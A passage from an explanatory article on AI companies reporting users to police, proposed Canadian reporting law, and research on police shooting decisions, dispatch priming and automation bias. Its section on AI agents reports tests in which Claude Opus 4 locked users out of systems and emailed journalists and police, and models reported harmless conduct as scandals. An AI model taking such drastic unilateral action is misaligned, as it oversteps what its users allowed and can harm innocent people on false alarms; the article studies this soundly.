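Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has reportedly made a similar referral. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee judged the threat credible and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge of making a written threat. The sheriff said she had used Claude like a "diary". *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) notes that the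 account comes from an arrest report and that Anthropic hasn't confirmed it.

If the alleged crime is writing the words, an arrest shows only that the user wrote them. A company that measured its precision by arrests could therefore look accurate even if most of the people it reported were venting.

These cases can't show how well referrals work in general. All three became news because of an arrest, and a mistaken referral would probably never have been reported.

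### Should companies have to report?

Canadian ministers have pressed companies to report more. According to paNOW, Solomon expects them to report "credible warning signs" quickly when public safety is at stake, not just review them internally. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would regulate if OpenAI didn't change. Eby wants a single national threshold for reporting people who plot or threaten violence. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked for changes to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, but Fraser's office replied that criminal law already applies to them.

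Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, supports considering a duty to report but doubts it would be easy to write. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Laidlaw argues that police should hear about a serious concern even if the danger isn't imminent. But Laidlaw calls a duty to report every suspicion "just not workable", because police don't have the capacity and the reports would include harmless behaviour. Laidlaw thinks a legal minimum might end up close to the policy OpenAI already had.

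The arithmetic supports Laidlaw's concern about capacity. If 0.01% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users wrote something suspicious enough to report each week, police around the world would receive 90,000 reports a week, compared with the 15 or so that OpenAI actually makes.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* against lowering the threshold, which he says would expose innocent users to police investigations and encourage companies to watch private conversations more closely. He would first require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and annual totals of their reports to the police. If those standards proved too strict, the government could set uniform ones. This order makes sense, since nobody can say how far to move a threshold without knowing what it currently catches. But totals alone don't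 reveal errors, and another attack could happen while the figures accumulate.

Giansante argues that AI companies should have a legal duty to report instead of setting their own rules, because banks must report transactions linked to money laundering and health professionals must report some patients who pose a serious threat. KevinMD's *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) objects that a health professional's decision to report is one part of a wider set of obligations that a chatbot doesn't have, including privacy, informed consent and acting in the patient's interest.

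Both sides are also arguing about incentives. Giansante expects companies that face no consequences for a missed threat to keep quiet. If the law punished only missed threats, a company would have an incentive to report too much, because a needless report mostly harms the user. Both effects follow from the cost rule, since a company will tend to weigh its own losses instead of society's. A reporting law could counter this by requiring companies to audit their false reports as well as their misses.

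Reporting users to police can also make the detector less effective, because people planning an attack may learn to keep quiet. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that some users will stop using chatbots to work through difficult emotions if they think anything they say could trigger a police report. These users may include people who could have been talked out of violence.

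#### An expert body between companies and police

Several writers propose that companies send worrying conversations to independent experts, who would decide whether to involve the police. Van Dort models this on the tipline for reporting child exploitation. Future of Good's *Danger was flagged, but not reported* also proposes binding legal thresholds, to be written with mental health professionals, police and privacy experts. Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged ChatGPT conversations.

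Such a body would be another stage of serial review, so its value depends on the evidence it has. If it received 198 cases from the city's independent reviewer and judged them independently and as accurately as that reviewer, it would remove 99 of the 100 false flags. If it saw only the same chat, it would repeat many of the earlier mistakes. It would do better with evidence that the company lacks, such as previous threats or access to weapons, but giving one body all this information would create a new privacy risk for people who may have done nothing wrong. It would also need to work quickly enough for the rare case in which an attack is hours away.

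### Where the law stands

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets a company give the police a user's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. No US law requires it to do so for threats of violence. Canadian law also permits disclosure in an emergency without requiring it. Van Dort reports that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to inform the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety.

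Canada's *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which the government introduced in June 2026, would cover chatbots and create a Digital Safety Commission. The Commission would have to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That wording doesn't require the risk to be imminent, so it would include the kind of case that OpenAI's 2025 test left out. But a suspicion of a risk can be very weak evidence, so the wording, read literally, would also cover a great many harmless users, and the Commission would have to narrow it.

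The bill does not itself require companies to follow these guidelines or to search conversations for harmful content. But it lets the government make regulations on how chatbots must respond when users express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and those regulations might include a duty to report. An Epoch Times article on the bill's AI provisions argues that unclear obligations, with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, would push companies to be too cautious. That concern would be much stronger if a regulation made reporting compulsory.

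A chatbot would also have to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expressed such an intention, and direct them to a crisis service staffed by people. A low threshold makes sense here, because a mistaken interruption does little harm and a correct one may help without involving the police.

The bill would require companies to disclose their criteria for notifying the police, the number of notifications and the agencies they notified. This would provide some of the information that Geist asked for and some that is missing from OpenAI's figure of 200. The bill doesn't require companies to disclose how many users they flagged, the outcomes of referrals or the number of false reports, though regulations could add these. The published version of a company's plan would have to omit the circumstances of each notification.

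The bill is not yet law. By 5 December 2026, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The guidelines would take longer. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition MP citing the government's estimate that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to become operational.

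### AI agents that report users themselves

An AI agent with access to email could contact the authorities before any employee has read the case. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (Anthropic, 2025) describes tests in which researchers gave Claude Opus 4 evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, access to a command line and an instruction to take initiative. The model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire if an agent received incomplete or misleading information.

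*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested several models in staged cases of misconduct. Some model families reported the misconduct to outsiders far more often than others. Agents reported more often when the prompt urged them to act morally, and less often when the task was more complex or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. A customer who edits a prompt or adds a tool can therefore change the threshold for a report without meaning to.

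Tests with staged misconduct measure something close to a hit rate, but not the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's tests with Petri (2025), a tool in which one AI model tests another in simulated situations, included some harmless cases. Models sometimes tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. The scenarios were artificial, and newer models may behave differently, but the results show that an agent can mistake harmless conduct for harm when it looks like a scandal.

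Suppose AI agents handle a million jobs, 100 of which involve serious crime. If they report half of the crimes and one in a thousand of the harmless jobs to the police, they will send 50 correct reports and 1,000 false ones. Now suppose they send those 1,050 cases to a trained reviewer instead, who has the 99% hit rate and 1% false-alarm rate of the earlier example and whose errors are independent of theirs. The police would then receive about 50 correct reports and 10 false ones. An agent that can alert a reviewer therefore has little need to be able to email the police itself, unless the reviewer is involved in the crime or can't respond in time.

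## Measure how people decide whether to shoot

Police who respond to an alert may have less than a second to decide whether the person in front of them is holding a gun. Like detectors, officers differ in how well they tell guns from phones and in how much evidence they need before acting. Psychologists have measured the first with d′ and the second with c.

### The shooter task

Most of the evidence comes from the *first-person shooter task*, a simple video game described by Correll, Park and colleagues in *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002). They designed it after New York police fired 41 shots at an unarmed Black man who had reached into his pocket. Each round has four steps:

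1. One to four photographs of empty places, such as parks and train stations, appear in turn for between half a second and a second each.
2. A man appears in the last photograph. He is Black or White, and holds either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone, wallet, camera or can.
3. The player presses "shoot" if he has a gun and "don't shoot" if he doesn't. The time limit is 850 milliseconds in the easier version and 630 in the harder one.
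4. The game shows whether the decision was right and updates the score.

The full game has 80 rounds, 20 for each combination of race and object. Players earn 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for holding fire on an unarmed one. They lose 20 points for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one.

Shooting an armed man counts as a hit, and shooting an unarmed man counts as a false alarm. The researchers calculate d′ and c from the hit and false-alarm rates, separately for Black and White targets, and leave out rounds in which the player responded too slowly.

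Players score best with a fairly lenient threshold for shooting. Half the men are armed, so the formula for the best evidence ratio gives β = (5 + 20) ÷ (10 + 40) = 0.5. For a player with a d′ of 2.5, the best c is ln 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or about −0.28.

### Race and the threshold

With the 850-millisecond limit, 40 students made few errors, but race affected their speed. They shot armed Black men about 10 milliseconds faster than armed White men, and took about 11 milliseconds longer to hold fire on unarmed Black men than on unarmed White men. With the 630-millisecond limit, race affected whether the 39 students in the analysis chose to shoot.

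| | Black targets | White targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed men shot (false alarms) | 16% | 12% |
| Armed men not shot (misses) | 7% | 12% |
| d′ | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| c | −0.24 | 0.03 |

The students could tell guns from harmless objects equally well whether the man was Black or White, but they shot Black men on weaker evidence. Under the game's scoring, their threshold for shooting Black men was almost ideal and their threshold for White men was too strict. If most of the men had been unarmed, as most people are outside the game, the more lenient threshold for shooting Black men would have been the worse one.

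The table leaves out six confusing pictures. In one, more than 90% of participants shot an unarmed Black man, and in another, a stripe on a man's shorts could pass for a gun. With the six pictures included, the difference in false alarms was no longer statistically significant, but the other results held.

Greenwald and colleagues found that race affected both d′ and the threshold. In their game, 106 students had to shoot criminals, signal safety to fellow police officers and do nothing to citizens. Criminals and officers both carried guns and differed only in race. Each student played two blocks of rounds with White criminals and Black officers, and two with the races swapped. Students found it harder to tell guns from harmless objects when Black people held them (an effect of 0.31 standard deviations), and needed less evidence to treat an object held by a Black person as a gun (0.27). They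 had to use race to decide what to do, whereas players in Correll and colleagues' game could ignore it, which may be why race also interfered with recognising the object.

In 2015 Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin combined 42 studies of racial bias in decisions to shoot. The studies had measured the bias in five ways, and their results were mixed. According to Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black*, participants were quicker to shoot armed Black targets than armed White ones, were slower to decide not to shoot unarmed Black targets than unarmed White ones, and had a lower threshold for shooting Black targets.

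Several later studies found the bias mainly with armed targets. In *Pulling away from the trigger*, participants shot armed Black men more often than armed White men, but race made no difference when the men were unarmed. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* tested about 440 police officers and civilians with Arab and White targets. Participants responded faster and made fewer errors with armed Arab men than with armed White men. In these studies, the bias in decisions appeared mostly as failures to shoot armed White men. Shootings of unarmed Black men prompted the research, but the evidence about unarmed targets is less consistent.

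The task is also too imprecise to screen individual officers. With 20 rounds of each kind and the error rates in the table, one person's racial difference in c has a standard error of almost 0.4, larger than the average bias of 0.27. Greenwald and colleagues found that individual scores on their own task were too inconsistent to relate to measures of prejudice.

### Police officers and the effect of practice

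*Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) compared 124 Denver police officers with 127 members of the public recruited at the city's motor vehicle offices. The study also tested 113 officers from 14 states at a training seminar. Everyone played 100 rounds with the 850-millisecond limit.

| | c, Black targets | c, White targets | d′, Black targets | d′, White targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
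| Denver community | −0.087 | −0.026 | 3.12 | 3.24 |
| Denver officers | −0.032 | 0.006 | 3.54 | 3.50 |
| Officers from 14 states | 0.014 | 0.009 | 3.42 | 3.43 |

Community members set a significantly lower threshold for shooting Black targets than White ones. Neither group of officers did, and both groups were better than community members at telling guns from harmless objects. Under the bell-curve model, the community averages correspond to shooting about 7.0% of unarmed Black men and 5.5% of unarmed White men. For Denver officers, both figures are about 4%.

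This does not firmly establish that police and the public differ, because the racial gap in c did not vary significantly across the three groups (p = 0.16). Among Denver officers, the gap was about 60% as large as in the community and close to significant (p = 0.07). The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with 31 officers and 45 community members under the 630-millisecond limit. Community members again set a lower threshold for Black targets (−0.30) than for White targets (−0.19), but officers did not (−0.07 and −0.12). This time the difference between the groups' racial gaps was close to significant (p = 0.059). The officers' advantage in telling guns from other objects was much clearer, with an average d′ of 2.3 for officers and 1.4 for community members.

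Race still affected officers' speed. With the longer limit, all three groups were slower to respond correctly to unarmed Black men and armed White men than to armed Black men and unarmed White men, by similar amounts. Correll and colleagues suggest that training leaves the association between Black people and danger in place but helps officers keep it from determining whether they shoot.

Practice had a similar effect on people who weren't police. Fifty-eight students played the game twice on one day and twice more 48 hours later. The racial gap in c was significant in the first game each day and gone in the second, so the improvement did not last between days. The gap in speed never changed. Plant and Peruche had seen a similar change among officers in 2005, in a task that showed a gun or harmless object over a picture of a face. The officers' errors showed racial bias in the first 80 rounds,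 but not significantly in the last 80.

The benefit of practice also depends on having attention to spare. In *When Practice Fails to Reduce Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot*, Singh, Axt and colleagues (2020) gave some students 116 rounds of practice and others almost none. All of them then did the shooting task while hearing numbers, which they either ignored or had to compare with 5 or with the previous number. Having to compare the numbers eliminated the benefit of practice and increased racial bias among the trained students. An officer on a call may also have to listen to a radio and watch bystanders, so a good result in a quiet room may overstate how much training will help.

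Experience can also reinforce a bias. *Modeling Decision Processes in the Use of Lethal Force* (Harder, 2020) summarises a 2013 study in which patrol officers showed no bias in the task, but officers from gang and street-crime units showed more bias than civilians. Both groups of officers had trained in shooting decisions. Working in gang units may have strengthened the officers' association between race and danger, although officers who choose such units may also have differed before they joined.

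### Realistic simulators give the opposite result

Pressing a button in response to a photograph is very different from confronting a suspect. In *The Reverse Racism Effect*, James, James and Vila (2016) tested 80 patrol officers from Spokane, Washington, in the kind of simulator police use for training. Officers wore their uniforms and carried real handguns modified to fire infrared light. They faced life-size video of a traffic stop, robbery, domestic dispute or suspicious person, and talked to the people on the screen. Eventually the suspect either drew a gun and started shooting or took out something harmless, such as a phone.

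Across 1,517 scenarios, officers took an average of 1.32 seconds to shoot armed Black suspects and 1.09 seconds to shoot armed White suspects. They shot unarmed White suspects in 54 of 387 scenarios (14%) and unarmed Black suspects in 2 of 274 (0.7%). The article describes officers as slightly more than three times less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects, but its counts give a ratio of about 19. It doesn't report how often officers failed to shoot armed suspects, so d′ and c can't be calculated.

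On a timed word-and-picture test, 96% of the officers linked Black faces with weapons at least slightly, but their scores did not predict whom they shot.

James and colleagues think officers hesitated because they feared the social and legal consequences of shooting a Black person. Researchers had found evidence of this fear in earlier interviews with more than 100 officers. James and colleagues doubt that the Spokane officers were trying to impress the researchers, because nobody had told the officers or the laboratory staff that the experiment was about race. The sessions also took place in 2012 and 2013, before the police shooting in Ferguson, Missouri, made the issue a national controversy.

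But James and colleagues had found the same pattern in earlier simulator studies, including among people who were not police. Fear for one's career can't explain the pattern in that group, although a wider fear of seeming prejudiced might.

Another explanation is that the videos of White suspects may have been more confusing. The researchers matched scenarios for the suspect's language, distance, movement and lighting, but different actors played the Black and White suspects, and neither their clothes nor the length of the videos matched exactly. Each officer saw at most seven harmless scenarios with a White suspect. If all officers saw the same seven, one video that fooled nearly everyone could account for almost all 54 mistakes. James and colleagues consider this unlikely because they controlled the scenarios closely. In the 2002 game, however, one of the 80 pictures fooled more than 90%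 of players, and a single confusing video would have a larger effect in a set of seven.

The tasks also require different decisions. A player in the button-pressing task must press a button even to hold fire, while an officer with a gun can hold fire by doing nothing. The officers also had about half a minute to observe each suspect's behaviour before the critical moment. These differences could make race matter less in a simulator, but they don't explain why its effect would reverse.

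### Decisions as evidence that builds up

Signal detection theory treats a decision as comparing a single observation with a threshold, and ignores how long the decision takes. This is a problem for the shooter task, where bias tends to appear in response times when the time limit is long and in errors when it is short. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, 2017) used a *drift diffusion model*, which accounts for both choices and response times. In this model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary for "shoot" or one for "don't shoot".

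| Part of the model | Meaning | How race could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, s | Where the evidence starts, from 0 at "don't shoot" to 1 at "shoot" | The player leans towards shooting before weighing the object |
| Drift rate, v | Average evidence gained per second, positive towards "shoot" | The same gun looks like stronger evidence in a Black man's hand |
| Distance between boundaries, a | How much evidence the player needs before deciding | The player is more hasty or more careful |
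| Non-decision time | Time spent taking in the picture and moving a finger | The player sees the picture or moves faster |

If the noise has a variance of 1 per second, the probability of shooting is

(1 − e^(−2vsa)) ÷ (1 − e^(−2va))

With a neutral start (s = 0.5), the average decision time is (a ÷ 2v) × tanh(va ÷ 2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The next table uses these formulas to compare two invented drift rates for armed men, 2.0 and 2.3, at three distances between the boundaries. Pleskac and colleagues estimated a distance of 1.36 under the 850-millisecond limit and about 1 under the 630-millisecond limit. The distance of 3 represents someone with more time.

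| Distance between boundaries | Misses, drift 2.0 | Misses, drift 2.3 | Decision time, drift 2.0 | Decision time, drift 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 11.9% | 9.1% | 190 ms | 178 ms |
| 1.36 | 6.2% | 4.2% | 298 ms | 271 ms |
| 3.00 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 746 ms | 651 ms |

The same difference in evidence appears mostly as errors when people are rushed, and as a difference in speed when they aren't. Officers in a simulator took more than a second, so the extra time could explain why a bias in decisions disappears there, but not why it reverses.

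Pleskac and colleagues fitted the model to four sets of data from White students. When they pooled the conditions that all four shared, race had no effect on the starting point, so players did not lean towards shooting Black men from the outset. Evidence for shooting built up faster when the armed man was Black, with a difference in drift of 0.19 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.39). Evidence against shooting was weaker when the unarmed man was Black, but the interval for that difference included zero. Players also set the boundaries slightly further apart for Black targets, so they waited for more evidence before deciding either way. They may have done this to avoid acting on a stereotype.

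Fitting the model revealed effects that the analysis of d′ and c had missed or misattributed. In the 850-millisecond study, c showed no clear racial bias because the errors did not follow the usual pattern, but the drift rate for guns was clearly higher for Black targets. In the pooled data, the racial difference in c changed with the time limit, while the difference in drift did not.

Signal detection theory can also make a change in the evidence look like a change in the threshold. When the objects were blurred, players shot fewer unarmed men (10% instead of 12%) and missed more armed ones (13% instead of 9%). By the usual formulas, they had adopted a stricter threshold, but in the diffusion model, the change was mainly due to weaker evidence from the blurred guns. If blurring makes both guns and phones look less threatening, both humps move in the same direction, and c changes even if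 the player's standard for shooting doesn't.

However, the diffusion model doesn't explain why the evidence builds up faster. Players might treat race itself as evidence of danger, or they might see the same object but count it as evidence for shooting even when it looks less like a gun. Pleskac and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate these possibilities, and the second is very close to a lower threshold. The pooled effect is also small, and researchers found it for armed targets, unarmed targets or both, depending on the study.

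Harder tested whether the bias came from seeing Black faces as more threatening. Participants rated faces for threat and played the shooter task 3 to 15 days later. They showed the usual bias in the diffusion model, but their threat ratings did not explain it.

### Do people adjust to how common guns are?

A well-placed threshold should become stricter as guns become rarer. D'Addario's master's thesis, *The Impact of Gun Prevalence and Background Race on Racial Bias* (2018), tested this on 112 students. Each played 576 rounds, scored as in the original game, with armed men in 25%, 50% or 75% of them. The table gives the reported error rates, with c and its best value calculated from the averages.

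| Share of men armed | Misses | False alarms | c | Best c for the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17% | 3.5% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 13% | 10% | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 75% | 4% | about 20% | −0.5 | −0.7 |

The students moved their threshold in the right direction and by about the right amount, but they always shot less readily than would have earned the most points. They may have disliked shooting unarmed men more than the point penalty reflected, and a high score earned them only a place in a raffle for gift cards.

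The racial bias also changed form. When 75% of the men were armed, the false-alarm rate was about 5 percentage points higher for Black targets than for White ones. When 25% were armed, that difference was only 0.1 points, but players failed to shoot armed White men about 5 points more often than armed Black men. The false-alarm rate in that condition was only 3.5%, which left little room for a racial difference. One student sample also can't show what happens when far fewer than 25% of the men are armed.

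*Developing scenarios that evoke shoot/don't-shoot errors* also found that the ratio of hostile to harmless people in a military simulator helped predict whether participants would shoot someone they shouldn't. A training course where most suspects are armed may therefore teach officers a threshold for shooting that is too low for ordinary patrols.

It is less clear whether people adjust as well when the consequences of errors change, because the original game, the 2007 police study, D'Addario's thesis and the diffusion study all used the same points. The task records which button people press and when, but not how confident they are, so it can test whether a threshold suits the base rate and the points, but not whether an officer's confidence is well calibrated. Testing calibration would require asking officers how confident they are immediately after each decision.

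#### Stress, fatigue and experience

More realistic exercises produce many false alarms. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 24 participants faced role players while carrying weapons with non-lethal training ammunition. All 24 fired at the armed attacker, six fired at an unarmed person who behaved aggressively, and two fired at an unarmed person who was passive. Both unarmed role players had been told to obey commands. In the *Heart rate of fire* simulations, false alarms occurred in about 20% of scenarios with clear-cut roles and in 6% of those where a person's hostility could change. Neither result isolates the effect of stress, because the participants did not also face the same scenarios calmly.

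Singh and colleagues report that earlier studies of fatigue and mental load generally found lower accuracy, but only one found more racial bias. A tired officer may wrongly shoot and wrongly hold fire more often without treating groups more unequally. In that case, the remedy would be rest or more time to decide rather than a different threshold.

Experience does seem to improve discrimination. Besides the difference between officers and the public, Correll and colleagues found in 2007 that officers with more training in searching buildings against live actors had a higher d′. The correlation was weak (0.20), and there was none for classroom, firing-range or video training. Where people look may partly explain this. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, found that accurate decisions were associated with precise attention to the relevant place.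 In one of the studies, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect had increased their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand from 18% to 71%. These comparisons can't rule out that better observers become elite officers, but *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (Heusler and Sutter, 2022) tested training directly. Police cadets who had practised controlling their gaze and attention made better decisions in live-fire scenarios than cadets who had spent 90 minutes on traditional firearms training.

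### How much does the task reveal about real shootings?

Joseph Cesario, a co-author of the diffusion study, has argued that shooter experiments provide little basis for explaining racial disparities in real police shootings. Half the men in the standard game are armed, a much higher share than among the people police meet. Players also lack most of what an officer would know, such as how the person is behaving, what crime may be under way, and what a dispatcher or an AI system has said. Even a real effect in the game might therefore be much larger, much smaller, or absent in police encounters.

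The game also simplifies what counts as a correct decision. James and colleagues point out that police may not shoot someone merely for having a weapon, because the law requires an immediate threat of death or serious injury. A player who shoots every man with a gun gets a perfect hit rate, but an officer who did the same would kill people who were lawfully armed or about to surrender.

The base-rate objection is strong. If the students adopted the best threshold for a world in which 1% of the men were armed, and their racial difference of 0.27 in c stayed the same, they would shoot about 0.55% of unarmed Black men and 0.25% of unarmed White men. The gap would shrink from about 4 percentage points to 0.3, but the ratio between the groups would grow from 1.4 to 2.2. In D'Addario's experiment, however, the difference in false alarms almost vanished when guns became rarer. So we can't use the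 standard game to estimate how much more often police shoot unarmed Black people than unarmed White people in the same circumstances.

The effect of context is harder to assess. An earlier experiment found that dangerous-looking backgrounds removed the racial bias because players became more willing to shoot White men as well. Pleskac and colleagues varied the background in three of their studies and found a different effect each time. Context may matter a great deal in real encounters, but changing the background photograph doesn't reliably reproduce its effect.

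Correll and colleagues had conceded part of this critique before Cesario made it, describing experiments as a supplement to studies of real shootings rather than a replacement. In Justice Department figures they cite, Black suspects were about five times as likely as White suspects, per head of population, to die at the hands of police. That figure can't separate officers' decisions from differences in crime, neighbourhood or how often police stop people. In the game, the experimenter decides who holds a gun, so a consistent difference in how players respond to Black and White targets must come from the players or the pictures. This is good evidence that race can affect a rapid decision, but little evidence of how often it does so on patrol.

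There is also some evidence that simple tasks measure a real skill. *Measuring lethal force performance in the lab* compared how people with varying experience performed on a video game and on a military-grade simulator, and found that the two were correlated. But a correlation in overall skill doesn't show that racial bias carries over from one to the other, and the results from Spokane suggest that it may not.

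A better test would combine the control of the game with the realism of the simulator. Researchers could film each scenario with both Black and White actors, use many more scenarios, and arm only a small share of the suspects. They would need to report both hits and false alarms for each group, and check that no single video was responsible for the result.

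## Pass an alert to someone who may use force

Players in the standard shooter task know nothing about a man until he appears on the screen, but an officer responding to an alert already expects a threat. The alert raises the officer's *prior*, the probability of a threat the officer assumes before seeing the person. The higher the prior, the less further evidence the officer needs before acting.

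The formula for the best threshold shows how much less. Suppose an officer has a d′ of 3 for telling guns from harmless objects and considers it equally bad to shoot an unarmed person and to fail to shoot an armed one.

| Probability of a gun that the officer expects | Armed people shot | Unarmed people shot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 93% | 7% |
| 75% | 97% | 13% |

Lowering the threshold makes sense if the alert is as reliable as the officer thinks. If only 1% of alerts are right and the officer believes 75% are, the officer will shoot unarmed people about a hundred times as often as a well-informed colleague would. The model shows how much harm a wrong belief about an alert could do, but it can't be used to predict how often police shoot people by mistake, because it leaves out waiting, talking and taking cover.

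### Dispatchers' messages in simulated encounters

Emergency dispatchers shaped officers' expectations long before AI systems did. *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) estimates from a Guardian database that officers had dispatch information before 64% of police shootings. In Cleveland in 2014, a caller reported someone pointing a pistol, but said the pistol was "probably fake" and the person was "probably a juvenile". The dispatcher did not pass on either remark. Within seconds of arriving, an officer fatally shot the person, a 12-year-old boy with an airsoft pistol.

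*Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (Taylor, 2020) reports a randomised experiment with 306 serving officers in a firearms simulator. When it was unclear whether a suspect was armed, officers relied heavily on what the dispatcher had told them. According to Police1, a trade publication, officers who expected a gun were much more likely to shoot a suspect who was holding only a phone. Forepaugh (2020), in *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming*, also used realistic simulations and found that the threat described in the dispatch message affected the decision more than the suspect's race did.

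Johnson and colleagues measured the errors in more detail with a modified shooter task. Before each round, a message appeared on the screen for two seconds. It always gave the man's race and sex correctly, and in half the rounds it added that he was armed, which was true 75% of the time. When the message didn't mention a weapon, 25% of the men were armed. Participants learned that the weapon information would generally be correct, but not how often. They had 650 milliseconds to respond.

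The table shows results from their third study, which tested 118 students and 100 police officers. About half of the officers played the version with messages. The d′ and c values follow from the average error rates.

| | Unarmed men shot | Armed men not shot | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers, message said "armed" | 21.7% | 14.5% | 1.84 | −0.14 |
| Officers, no weapon mentioned | 13.3% | 25.0% | 1.79 | 0.22 |
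| Students, message said "armed" | 29.2% | 18.9% | 1.43 | −0.17 |
| Students, no weapon mentioned | 18.5% | 32.9% | 1.34 | 0.23 |

The weapon message hardly changed how well people told guns from harmless objects, but it made them shoot on weaker evidence. Officers recognised the objects better than students did, yet the message lowered their threshold almost as much (0.36 for officers, 0.39 for students).

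These participants relied on the message less than an ideal player would have. If both errors are equally bad, the best c differs by about 1.2 between a 25% and a 75% chance of a gun, and the officers' c shifted by less than a third of that. An ideal player would have shot about 37% of the unarmed men whom the message identified as armed. The experiment therefore shows that even a cautious reaction to a fairly reliable message puts unarmed people at risk. If a detector is nearly always wrong and officers react to its alerts as they did to these messages, they get the extra false alarms with almost none of the benefit. Johnson and colleagues tested only one level of reliability, so their study can't show how far officers would discount a source they knew to be unreliable.

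Several officers and students said they had tried to ignore the weapon information, but their error rates show that they failed. In the diffusion model, the message changed how quickly evidence built up once the man appeared. The starting point moved slightly the other way, towards not shooting. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people who expect a gun may ask "is he holding a gun?" instead of "what is he holding?", without noticing the difference. They didn't test this directly, but if it is right, telling officers to keep an open mind will not be enough.

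An alert can also change what an officer thinks is at stake. In a second study, 102 students each played under two scoring systems. They shot 39% of unarmed men when the points rewarded shooting and 21% when the points rewarded holding fire.

The messages about race had a different effect. With no message, students shot 23% of unarmed Black men and 18% of unarmed White men. When a message gave the man's race beforehand, Johnson and colleagues found no racial bias in the students' errors. Knowing the race early may have given the students time to control a stereotype. But a message that mentioned only race also meant that the man was probably unarmed, so the study can't show that the racial information alone caused the difference.

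### When the advice comes from a machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured how often people abandon their own judgement in a simulated drone mission. Each of the 135 participants in the first experiment completed 12 rounds:

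1. Eight aerial pictures appeared for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians.
2. One picture returned without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.
3. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed. Its answers were random, but participants didn't know that.
4. The participant answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

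When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases and reversed the decision to kill or spare in 61.9%. When it agreed, they almost never changed their answer. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. Accuracy would have fallen further, to about 46%, if participants had been equally likely to switch from right and wrong answers, but they were more likely to switch when they had been wrong.

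Someone who is right 72% of the time should defer only to an adviser who is right more often. Participants had no evidence that the robot was more accurate than they were. Its introduction described it as fallible and stressed that the final decision was theirs, and they never learned whether an answer had been correct. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to follow it. Participants who switched had also been less confident in their first answer than those who kept theirs (49 versus 66 on a 100-point scale), and switching did not make them more confident.

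Participants had little to judge by except their memory of a symbol they had seen briefly. A guard who can study a clear photograph may be better at resisting bad advice. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend to model real military targeting, and they tested only worthless advice. Deferring to a more accurate system would often be the right choice.

*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes another experiment, in which participants had to identify a terrorist in a group. None of those who judged unaided chose person C. When participants heard that an AI had identified C, 35% chose C, and all of them said they did so because they trusted the AI.

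Such trust varies between people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an identification task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this automation bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent. A short briefing on AI could therefore lead staff to trust it more without helping them judge when they should.

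A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The military group had better calibrated views of AI and less automation bias. The study takes this as a sign that training can help, although people who choose a military academy may differ from the public before training. It also warns that some risks come from decisions higher up in an organisation, and proposes experiments with teams. Tests of individuals can't show what happens when one person correctly rejects an alert and another passes it on.

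### The Baltimore County alert

Exactly that happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. The county's schools use software from a company called Omnilert to search security-camera images for guns. Trained staff in the school system's safety department are supposed to confirm or cancel each alert, and they notify the police only if they confirm it. Other administrators receive alerts "for awareness". Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

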